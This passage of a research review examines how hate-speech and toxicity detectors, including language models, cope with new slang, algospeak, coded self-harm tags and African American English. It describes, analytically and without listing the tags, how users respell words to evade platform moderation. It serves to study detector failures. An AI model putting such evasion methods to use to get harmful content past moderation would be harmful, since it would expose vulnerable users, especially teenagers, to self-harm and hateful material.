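The changing share of hateful posts accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's decline. By the same calculation, its recall in 2022 was again about 81%, but the proportion of harmless posts it flagged rose to about 36%. If it had been failing to recognise new insults, its recall should have fallen. The changing share explains nearly all of mT0-large's decline, because in both years that model caught about 49% of hateful posts and flagged about 44% of harmless ones.

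Some models may really have become worse. By this method, FLAN-T5-xl's recall fell from about 74% to 66%, and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 23% to 30%. But the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, half of them hateful, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Hateful language may still have changed between 2017 and 2022. The test does not identify which posts contain new words or words with changed meanings, so a model could miss most of those posts and still have steady overall recall. The result is mainly a reason to be careful with F1, because a team that tracks it over time could conclude that its detector is out of date when its users have only become less hateful.

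### Replacing one word with a new one

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* changes the vocabulary directly. It uses 341 pairs of sentences from an existing test of new English words. In each pair, one sentence contains a neologism that came into use between 2020 and 2023, and the other says the same thing without it, so a detector should classify both the same way. Some of the neologisms name new things ("long covid"), some combine old parts ("doomscrolling"), and some are old words with a new sense ("ice" for a petrol or diesel vehicle).

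Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large was the least stable, at 16%, and GPT-4o's rate was 9.4%. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Perspective's rate was only 2.9%, and it had the highest macro-F1, 0.71. Stability alone does not show that a detector works, however, since OpenAI's Moderation API was perfectly stable only because it gave every sentence the same label.

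The experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues lacks a control in which the same words are replaced with familiar synonyms. Any edit may change a model's classification when its score is close to the threshold, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the words being new. Old words with new senses caused slightly fewer changes on average (5.3%) than new combinations of old parts (6.5%), but the difference is too small to show whether newness was the cause.

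The pairs are also mostly harmless. If the Moderation API labelled every sentence harmless, its macro-F1 of 0.48 implies that about 94% of them were, which leaves around 20 hateful pairs. FLAN-T5-large's label changed in about 54 pairs, so most of those must have been harmless. The experiment shows that a single word can change how a detector labels a harmless sentence, but it provides little evidence of how often a new word causes a detector to miss a hateful sentence.

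### Training on examples meant to fool a detector

Adversarial training is one way to make a detector less dependent on particular words. People write examples that fool the current model, and developers train the next version on them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues included a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, from each of four successive rounds of this process.

| Version | F1 on HateCheck | Average F1 on posts from 2017 to 2022 | Verdicts changed by a neologism | F1 on the neologism sentences |
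|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| Round 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| Round 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 5.0% | 0.54 |
| Round 4 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 6.5% | 0.57 |

Over the four rounds, F1 on HateCheck's short test cases rose from 0.62 to 0.95, but no later version beat the first on the Reddit posts or the neologism sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that examples written to fool a model may differ too much from what people ordinarily write. The yearly scores of rounds 1 and 4 are almost equal, so there is evidence that the extra rounds didn't help with real posts, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

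The paper concludes more broadly, from all 20 models, that standard benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance on changing language. It ranks the models on four such benchmarks and compares each ranking with those from the two new tests. A rank correlation of +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, between −0.07 and −0.31, and the eighth is +0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so even at face value the correlations do not establish that the rankings disagree.

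The published correlations also conflict with the published scores. The paper reports a correlation of −0.27 between HateCheck and the yearly posts, but ranking the 20 models by the scores in its own tables gives about +0.70, with a 90% interval from 0.44 to 0.85. The other three benchmarks also correlate positively with the yearly test, between 0.66 and 0.75. The standard benchmarks therefore separated strong models from weak ones fairly well, but they were worse at identifying the best. The three models with the highest HateCheck scores, all adversarially trained, came ninth, tenth and eleventh on the yearly posts.

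### Why models don't know new words

Three benchmarks from 2026 test what models know about new words, but not whether they can detect harm. They cover Korean and Chinese, so their exact figures may not apply to English slang, but they include much newer models than *Hatevolution* does.

The most obvious reason a model doesn't know a word is that the word appeared after its training cutoff. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 Korean neologisms by their earliest known use and asked 21 models to define words from before and after each model's cutoff. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the older words and 11.1% of the newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data run to February 2026, correctly defined 57.5% and 19.5%. A model can define some words from after its cutoff because their parts reveal the meaning, or because they may have circulated before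 their earliest recorded use.

In a closer look at five models, each could define only 13 to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, so the cutoff doesn't cleanly separate known words from unknown ones. A likely reason is that people write little about a word in its first few months, so a model's training data may contain it only a handful of times. Letting the models search the web only partly closed the gap.

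Rarity matters even for words that are several years old. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words from Korean online news between 2020 and 2024. Most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared. Even so, when choosing which of five new words fitted a gap in a sentence, the models were right only 47% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 66%. The researchers conclude that training cutoffs alone can't explain these scores and that the words' low frequency probably contributes. Slang that circulates mainly in private chats and games may be even rarer in training data than words that reached the news.

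A model may also misread a word because the fragments it splits the word into suggest the wrong meaning. One Korean neologism joins "hell" to "Kosdaq", the name of a stock index. Its first two syllables spell the Korean for "health", and GPT-5.4 explained it as a blend of "health" and "doctor". No model in the study had an F1 score above 50 out of 100 for recovering the original words behind blends and abbreviations. People who write algospeak can cause such misreadings deliberately.

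Kim and colleagues also found that the commercial models defined 37% of institutional terms but only 27% of colloquial ones. Most institutional terms are phrases made of whole words, while half of the colloquial ones are blends or abbreviations that drop parts of the original words. This suggests that informal vocabulary is harder partly because of how people form it, and would stay harder even if it were just as common.

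It is less clear how much the splitting itself lowers accuracy. Korean attaches grammatical particles to nouns, which changes the string of characters a model has to split. When Lee and colleagues attached particles to the answer choices, accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points on average. But adding particles also changes the grammar of the question, and none of the three benchmarks compares the same word split in different ways.

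### How much a usage example helps

Models define new words considerably better when given an example of the word in use. In tests of commercial models by Kim and colleagues, one example sentence raised the share of words from after the models' cutoff that they could define from 11.1% to 31.2%. For older words, the share rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. The models did much better when choosing from four options to fill a gap in a sentence, picking the right word for 83.3% of the words from after their cutoff. This is weaker evidence of understanding, since a model can succeed by ruling out the other options.

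In *KoNeoBench*, giving models an example sentence raised the average score for their definitions from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10, and GPT-5.4's from 7.5 to 8.7. Without examples, scores were clearly lower for more recent words, and adding examples reduced that decline. A Gemini model marked the definitions somewhat more generously than a human expert who marked 250 of them, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

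*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms, including numbers that stand for phrases they sound like, such as "886" for "bye-bye". Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, did best, correctly defining 67.7% of the words without an example. GPT-5.1 reached 50.9%, and most models scored below 40%. Three native speakers familiar with Chinese internet slang averaged 85.6% on a sample.

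GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 had all failed to define 1,058 of these words. When given one example sentence per word, each model could define between 37% and 50% of them. With three sentences, each could define between 53% and 67%, which still left at least a third undefined. These gains may be larger than a service would see in practice, because a language model wrote the sentences after reading the correct definitions, and they may reveal the meaning more clearly than ordinary messages do.

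A detector sees a slang word inside a message, which can help a model infer what the word means, so test scores for words shown alone understate what the model can work out. The meaning of "rizz" is fairly easy to guess from "He has so much rizz, everyone wants to sit with him", but a one-word reply such as "bet" gives no context. A service could add other examples of the word to the prompt, but only if somebody has already noticed the word and collected them.

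### Knowing a word and detecting harm

Understanding a word is a different task from detecting harm. A model that can explain "let him cook" may still misjudge whether a particular use of it is harmful. A detector can also recognise the hostility in "everyone hates you, you absolute [unknown word]" without understanding the last word.

The 2026 benchmarks leave out most of what would be difficult for a harm detector. Zhao et al. removed harmful entries. Lee et al. and Kim et al. covered only new forms, not old words with new meanings, because new meanings are hard to date. Their results therefore concern changes in P(x) and provide almost no evidence about familiar words that have become insults.

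*CNEO-BENCH* contains 850 old words with new meanings. For each word, models had to pick which of four sentences containing it used the new meaning. GPT-5.1 picked correctly for 96.5% of the words, although it could define only 54.9% of them without context. However, the other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could find the answer by picking the sentence that differed from the rest. A detector can't do this because it receives one message and has nothing to compare it with.

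The *Hatevolution* results also suggest that a system can be better at explaining new words without being better at classifying sentences that contain them. GPT-4o can explain new words in plain language, while Perspective only returns scores. Yet on the sentences with neologisms, Perspective had the higher macro-F1, 0.71 against 0.66, and changed its classification less than a third as often.

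## Algospeak on social platforms

Unlike most new slang, algospeak is a response to detectors. When a platform starts acting on a word, some users respell or replace it. Others copy the new form, which spreads until the platform detects it too and users need another.

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports on interviews with 19 TikTok creators, some of whom had seen TikTok learn to recognise altered spellings. One said that it had learned to read "s3x" as "sex", so people now had to write "seggs". A sex educator expected the system to learn "seggs" as well, because it appeared so often in the educator's videos.

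Each round of this cycle produces both missed violations and false flags. Suppose 1,000 posts a day contain a new spelling and 50 of them break the rules. A detector that doesn't recognize the spelling misses all 50. If its developers then update it to treat the spelling like the original word, it catches the 50 but also flags the other 950, including posts by educators who respelled the word because the platform had wrongly flagged them before. Both the educators and the people breaking the rules then look for another spelling. The educators would not need to respell words if the detector could distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones.

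An altered word can stay in use even after a platform stops acting on the word it replaced. Kendra Calhoun, a linguistic anthropologist, gives an example in an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. Users wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it aloud as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video popularized the mistake, and lesbian users began using the phrase to describe themselves.

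### Why people alter words

The creators interviewed were 19 to 32 years old, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The researchers found them by searching TikTok for 70 altered terms. Everyone in the sample had therefore used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

Most of the creators had received at least one violation notice, and all of them said the posts were harmless. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed the video for harassment or bullying. The creator found that partly censoring the word kept videos up. A queer creator repeatedly had posts removed for hate speech after using a slur in its reclaimed sense. Another creator disguised the word "murder" when discussing novels.

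These are the creators' own accounts, and creators are not neutral judges of whether their posts broke the rules. But the mistakes they describe are plausible because they match errors researchers have measured in other detectors, such as flagging reclaimed slurs and text that mentions abuse to condemn it.

Altering words also burdens the people who do it. Six of the 19 creators said that the side benefits of algospeak, such as humour, did not make up for the frustration of having to use it. The sex educator complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making helpful videos.

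Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok users most often altered words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sex. "White" was one of the words they replaced most inventively, because many users believed that any mention of race was risky. Calhoun told Yates that people from all backgrounds altered words, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression mainly belonged to marginalised groups. Many of the examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators.

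The habit then spread to posts that TikTok was unlikely to remove. Calhoun and Fawcett found people altering words to be creative, to comment on society or to signal their politics. A later survey reached a similar conclusion, summarised by one of its researchers in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025). The main motive for altering a word was the belief that TikTok moderated the subject, but some users, particularly Black users, also did it to play with language. Others alter words purely as a precaution. According to *Among the New Words* (2024), a column in the journal *American Speech*, some people avoid any mention of violence, race or mental health "just in case".

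Some people do use algospeak to spread harm. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined potentially harmful videos of teenagers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Kwai, another video app. At least 11.05% of these videos had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

A platform cannot judge from that figure how suspicious a coded term is, because the figure leaves out harmless videos. Suppose 2% of all videos are harmful and 11% of those contain coded terms, while 5% of harmless videos contain them too. Then only about 4% of the videos with coded terms are harmful. If harmless videos hardly ever contained such terms, the share would be far higher. A detector that treats altered words as a sign of harm therefore relies on harmless users rarely altering words, but the TikTok studies suggest that many of them do.

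### What users believe and what platforms do

Users can't observe a platform's detector, so they infer its rules from what happens to their posts. Some of that evidence is reliable. TikTok tells users when it removes a video for a violation, and several of the creators had temporarily lost the ability to upload or had lost an account. TikTok also recognized some altered words. When the researchers searched for their 70 terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. Klug and colleagues also cite earlier research that found TikTok had restricted the visibility of disabled and obese creators who had broken no rule.

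There is much less evidence about which word, if any, caused a particular decision. Five creators believed TikTok had "shadowbanned" them, or hidden their videos without telling them. Three others thought people sometimes blame shadowbanning when a video is simply less popular than they expected, and one called algospeak "a hyper-paranoid kind of language".

Trial and error can easily mislead creators about which wording avoids suppression. One creator said that TikTok suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and let it through on the eleventh attempt, after the creator had changed many words. The changes may have worked, but if every upload had a one-in-ten chance of spreading whatever its wording, at least one of eleven attempts would succeed about 69% of the time, and the creator would still remember the wording of the successful one.

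Calhoun told Yates that there were no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices. Without them, nobody outside the company can compare how often it removes posts with the plain word and posts with the altered one.

China Media Project (2022) reports that the Chinese platform Douyin sent the author Li Shanglong eight violation notices in one day over his choice of words, and that each one interrupted his live stream. Yet a Douyin vice president has said that the company restricts words only in e-commerce and that the circulating lists of "sensitive words" are rumours. Both accounts could be true if Li was selling something in his streams, but a viewer who saw the interruptions might well start avoiding the same words in ordinary videos.

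### Altered words in 200,000 videos

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Andy Zhao, 2026) measures how often creators alter words in their captions. It covers 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, usually to a much larger audience. The narrators say each word normally, so comparing the captions with the audio reveals the altered words.

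Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software and used a version of GPT-4o to look for altered words. He then checked the results by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary covers only cases where Latin letters replace Chinese characters, so the true number is higher.

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Even the riskiest words usually appeared in their normal form. Creators altered 5.5% of words about killing, the highest rate of any topic, and 3.2% of words about death. Across all topics, Zhao's counts add up to about 90,000 alterations in 3.3 million uses, or 2.7%.

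Creators altered superlatives and words such as "first" more than 10,000 times, though these words have little to do with violence or sex. Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce the ban on merchants. These creators were summarizing films, not advertising, so they seem to have applied a rule for sellers to ordinary speech.

Zhao also ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that warn creators about sensitive terms. Together the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands of terms that creators had left alone. The mismatch shows that there was no single list of forbidden words that everyone followed. It doesn't show who was right, because the tools are also based on guesses about moderation.

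Zhao expected creators to be more careful when they had money at stake. Some channels insert an advertisement into a video and read it out themselves, and a video that Douyin suppresses might cost them the sponsor. But the videos with embedded advertising had a lower alteration rate, by 1.3 percentage points, after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. For the 189 most frequently altered words, the rate was 3.1 points lower. (The paper's text calls this second figure an increase, but its table and abstract both give a decrease.)

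The pattern varied by topic. This table compares videos with advertising to videos without it that the same channels posted on the same day.

| Topic of the words | Altered in videos without advertising | Altered in videos with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and "first" | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Blood | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Medicine | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Police | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Killing | 6.5% | 3.6% |
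| Poison and drugs | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Zhao's explanation is that sponsored creators pay more attention to what platforms explicitly warn about and less to rumours. The results for superlatives fit this well, and some of those alterations may come from the advertisement itself, where the law does apply. The results for medicine fit less well, because the alteration rate hardly changed even though Douyin also warns sellers about medical claims. Only 498 videos had embedded advertising, so the differences for single topics could be unreliable. Zhao doesn't know why creators altered other words less.

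Zhao concludes that beliefs about moderation drive algospeak more than moderation itself does. The data partly support this, since creators altered words that Douyin says it allows in ordinary videos. But Zhao had no record of which videos Douyin removed or hid, so he could not test whether the creators' fears were justified. Studying altered words also misses subjects that creators avoid completely, which is probably why his dictionary contains hardly any political terms.

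Altered words can also appear on platforms that never moderated the originals. The captions Zhao studied were on YouTube, but creators probably wrote many of them with Douyin in mind. When people post the same video on several platforms, the strictest platform's rules influence the wording on all of them. A detector can therefore encounter algospeak that is unrelated to its own platform's rules.

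### A model of the trade-off

If someone alters a message enough, a detector will probably fail to recognise it, but so will readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this into a mathematical model. Let d be the amount of alteration. The share of readers who still understand the message is approximately

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

This is an S-shaped curve that falls as d rises. At d = β, half of the readers still understand, and a larger α makes the fall steeper. The chance that a detector flags the message, D(d), also falls as d rises. A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible chooses the d that maximises

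U(d) × (1 − D(d))

With some invented numbers, the best choice for the writer lies in the middle:

| Alteration | Readers who would understand | Chance of detection | Expected share of readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Heavy | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The model suggests that a detector can be useful even if people can evade it. If the chance of detecting a moderately altered message rose from 40% to 70%, the writer would reach only 24% of readers with it. Heavier alteration would not help, because most readers would no longer understand the message. A sex educator whose posts a detector wrongly flags faces the same pressure and also loses readers by altering them.

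The value of β depends on what writers and readers have in common. Close friends or members of a small community can alter their messages more, because they can understand each other where strangers could not. The model fits someone trying to reach a mass audience better than a group that wants to keep outsiders away, since such a group may intend to lose most readers.

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 English sentences containing false claims about COVID-19. They altered each sentence in seven ways and at five levels of intensity, which gave 700 items. In separate tasks, seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. The researchers used success at reconstruction as a measure of comprehension.

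Testing each model on each kind of alteration gave 49 combinations. More alteration significantly reduced detection in 42 of them and comprehension in 33. Both results support the general pattern of a trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood, but the combinations are not fully independent because they all used the same 20 sentences.

Some alterations disrupted detection even though the models could still reconstruct most of the words. In other cases, the models kept flagging statements they could no longer reconstruct. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can react to an unusual pattern without recovering its meaning. Such a detector would probably also flag harmless messages that contain unusual patterns. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because every sentence tested was misinformation.

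The experiment tested comprehension only with language models, which may be a poor substitute for teenagers in particular. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's tests, young people understood their generation's slang far better than any model did. If the same gap exists for altered words, young readers could follow messages that the models could not, and algospeak would work over a wider range than the experiment suggests.

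Detection also depends on the type of content. A model has to work out what a statement claims to judge whether it is misinformation. Readers can recognize hostility even when they don't know one of the words, so detection of bullying may fall more slowly than detection of misinformation. Fillies and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and have not tested hate speech.

### Coded self-harm and eating-disorder communities

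This cycle of blocking and respelling is older than TikTok. In the mid-2010s, Instagram stopped people from searching for an obvious self-harm hashtag. The physician Megan Moreno told the radio station KNKX that users then added a letter to the end of the tag, and when Instagram blocked the longer version, they added another.

*Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 200 public posts that used one of these respelled tags. The posts led to other tags, some of which looked like ordinary words or names. A later review, *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), notes that the number of search results for each tag grew substantially over 150 days. Only about a third of the tags triggered a content warning or a list of sources of help.

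The coded tags were not hard to work out. Moreno told KNKX that anybody with an internet connection could have done much the same study. Once a researcher knew one tag, they could find the others in the posts. The community's secrecy therefore doesn't fully explain Instagram's gaps. But a tag that is also an ordinary word is harder to act on than a respelling. A Tumblr policy director made this point to BuzzFeed News for *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags*, using the example of a tag that is also a common first name.

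Communities that promote eating disorders changed their language in a similar way. In 2012, after press reports about these communities, several platforms promised to act. Instagram banned searches for some tags and attached warnings to others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted respelled versions of the moderated tags. According to Zhao's summary of their findings, the communities that did this became stronger.

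Some users later stopped labelling their posts at all. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (Gerrard, 2018) describes people who avoided hashtags and any other wording that would connect their posts with eating disorders. A text detector then has no altered word to learn, so it would have to find the harm in other text around the post, such as its comments, or leave the task to systems that analyse images and accounts.

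More recently, *Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) examined 400 TikTok posts about self-harm, collected between January and April 2024. The researchers found 102 of the posts through tags known from earlier research and the other 298 through TikTok's recommendations to an account that imitated an interested adolescent. The account liked and saved posts about self-harm, and TikTok showed it more of them.

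None of the 400 posts carried a warning from TikTok, and 97.5% of the accounts behind them were still active. These figures show that an interested teenager could find a good deal of this material, with no warnings on it. The researchers also conclude that most of the content had got past moderation, but their figures don't measure how much TikTok missed, because they could only collect posts that were still online. If TikTok had already removed nine out of ten such posts, the sample would have looked much the same.

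It is also unclear how many of the posts broke TikTok's rules, which allow posts that raise awareness or offer support as long as they don't show graphic images or methods. Under 1% showed blood, although 13.5% showed objects that people use to injure themselves. Most posts neither endorsed nor condemned self-harm. In about 11%, the person said self-harm had made them feel better, while 12.5% discussed stopping, usually as a hope or a continuing effort. Only 2.5% encouraged others not to self-harm, and 1.3% included a request for help.

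The same community can therefore both comfort people and make self-harm seem normal, sometimes in a single post. Someone who writes about scars may receive sympathy from people who understand, along with the message that injury is an ordinary way to cope. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* (2025) describes a more clearly harmful pattern in which people compared scars and worried that their own were not serious enough. Many of the references were indirect, and some were purely visual.

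*Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) discusses research in which slang keeps outsiders from understanding, but also strengthens a group's identity and helps new members gain acceptance. Members would therefore have a reason to keep using code words even if a platform stopped blocking the plain terms.

### Whether banning terms helped

In 2016 Georgia Tech announced the results of Chancellor and colleagues with a headline that began *Banning words on Instagram doesn't help* and continued with the claim that it made matters worse. Their data show that the bans failed to eliminate the communities, but it is harder to establish that the bans strengthened them. Instagram was growing quickly between 2011 and 2014, so a community could have grown just as much, or more, without a ban.

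A ban also changes the mix of people who remain. Suppose 1,000 people post under a tag and 200 of them encourage others to harm themselves. If a ban drives away 600 of the other 800, the share who encourage self-harm rises from a fifth to half. Posts under the respelled tag then look much worse on average, even though there are no more harmful posts than before. Counting those posts doesn't show what happened to the 600 who left. Some may have recovered or lost interest, and others may have moved to another platform or lost friends they relied on.

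A ban might still protect people who have not yet joined. In interviews for *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere* (2020), people who had posted pictures of their injuries on Instagram often said they had first followed accounts with similar pictures. They also knew these pictures attracted more attention than their others. If fewer people came across such accounts by chance, fewer might start posting. But people may already have been injuring themselves when they followed the accounts, so the order of events does not prove that the pictures caused anything.

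Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that restrictions slow recruitment. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2022) studied communities that Reddit had made harder to reach. Fewer new people joined, but existing members wrote as toxically as before. Those communities were not about self-harm, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that a ban can benefit everyone else even if it doesn't change how existing members behave.

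According to the interview study, blocking hashtags is probably not enough. Users can create new ones, so human moderators still have to check the content, which is an enormous amount of work. Blocking such content on one platform may also just move it to another. That would protect people who use only the first platform, but it could lead others to platforms with less supervision.

A tag is a crude indicator of what a post contains, so blocking one also hides harmless posts. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (2020) reviews studies of posts with self-harm or suicide tags, in which between 9% and 66% of the posts actually contained such content. The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things. The lowest figure covers only explicit images of self-harm, so the remaining 91% were not all harmless.

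People may depend on some of the hidden posts. *Digital mental health and hidden support* cites research suggesting that young people can feel marginalised and stigmatised when they aren't allowed to share posts about self-harm. Wadham (2025), in a thesis based partly on interviews, rejects dividing posts into good ones that tell a story of recovery and bad ones that encourage harm. Many posts fit neither description. A policy that permits only recovery stories would exclude people who are not recovering, and they may need support the most.

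These hashtag studies measure language and visibility. They show that banning terms changed both and that some people kept posting using other terms, but not whether the bans reduced self-harm or eating disorders. To find that out, researchers would need to follow people, including those who stopped posting, and compare them with similar people the bans did not affect.

A platform can respond to a code word without banning it. When someone searches for a self-harm term, it can offer a helpline, as TikTok did for some of the terms in the creator study. In the Georgia Tech announcement, the researchers suggest that Instagram could show recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar ones. These responses make false positives less harmful, because a person who meant something else sees an irrelevant suggestion but doesn't lose a post. They also give users less reason to invent new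 words, at least if people can still find what they were looking for. If a helpline replaces all the results, the search is still blocked, and users may try to get around it.

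## Dialect bias in toxicity classifiers

Speakers of African American English (AAE) can trigger a harm detector without meaning any harm. In AAE, for example, "his ass" can be a pronoun meaning "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered two versions of the same sentence into Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. A friendly greeting scored 7% in standard English and 90% in an AAE version with a reclaimed slur.

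Annotators who don't know African American English (AAE) label harmless sentences in it as offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to associate AAE with offence. When a service then applies the same threshold to everyone's scores, it flags AAE speakers more often.

### How the labels become biased

Sap and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets that researchers often used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. To find the tweets in African American English (AAE), Sap and colleagues used an existing model that estimates dialect from a tweet's words, trained on tweets matched to census data on the places they came from.

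The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35). The correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". Annotators seem to have treated AAE more as rude than as hateful.

The way researchers collected the tweets probably contributed to this bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that the smaller dataset began with a search for words from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech terms. Some of those words are common in AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets, all containing a listed word. The larger dataset combines a random sample with tweets found using the same list. Almost half of the crowdworkers who labeled it were in Venezuela,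 and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all knew enough English for the task.

To test how much annotators' assumptions mattered, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the text. The researchers told a second group each tweet's likely dialect and encouraged a third to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five ratings per condition. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

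| What annotators knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the annotator. The text was the same in each condition, so part of the label must come from what annotators assume about the writer. The experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings are more accurate. Some of the tweets may have been truly abusive, and annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge.

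Comparing outsiders' labels with those of people who speak the dialect gives a better idea of whose labels are right. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three Black speakers of AAE and nine people who don't speak it label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The outsiders found more disgust in tweets with many AAE features than the speakers did. Features that involve profanity, such as "his ass", also influenced the outsiders' labels more than the speakers'. However, three people can't represent every AAE speaker, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

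Annotators' beliefs affect their toxicity ratings, as does their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) reports two online studies with politically and demographically diverse participants. According to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The same annotator can therefore cause a classifier to produce false positives for Black users and to miss hate aimed at them. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share.

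### What classifiers learn from the labels

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English (those resembling tweets from mostly White areas). Some of the tweets not labelled offensive had the separate label "hate speech", so not all of them were harmless. The second classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones.

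Yet the first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so a team that compared only accuracy would conclude that it favoured AAE speakers. Its accuracy on AAE could be this high because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. The classifier was wrong about 5.7% of AAE tweets, and it wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive ones as offensive. Even if all its errors were of this kind, non-offensive tweets made up at most 5.7 / 46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets. Annotators had therefore labelled at least 88% of them offensive, and a classifier could score well by calling almost everything in AAE offensive.

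The classifier also made the opposite error more often for white-aligned English. Among tweets labeled offensive or hateful, it classified 7.9% of white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of AAE tweets.

The pattern carried over to tweets outside the training data. On average, the first classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. In a second collection, from users who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by Black users and 13.5% for tweets by White users. This comparison doesn't depend on software that guesses a tweet's dialect. The gap may be smaller there because many Black people don't use AAE in every tweet, or at all. Neither collection had human toxicity labels, so the researchers had to assume that tweets from the two groups were equally toxic on average.

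Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps with five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets from people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. This table gives one label from each dataset.

| Who labelled the training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
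| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers, smaller dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, larger dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Using activists as annotators did not prevent the gap. The only significant exception across all the labels was "racism" in the first dataset, a label the classifier gave to 0.1% of AAE tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones. Most of that dataset's racist examples were about Muslims.

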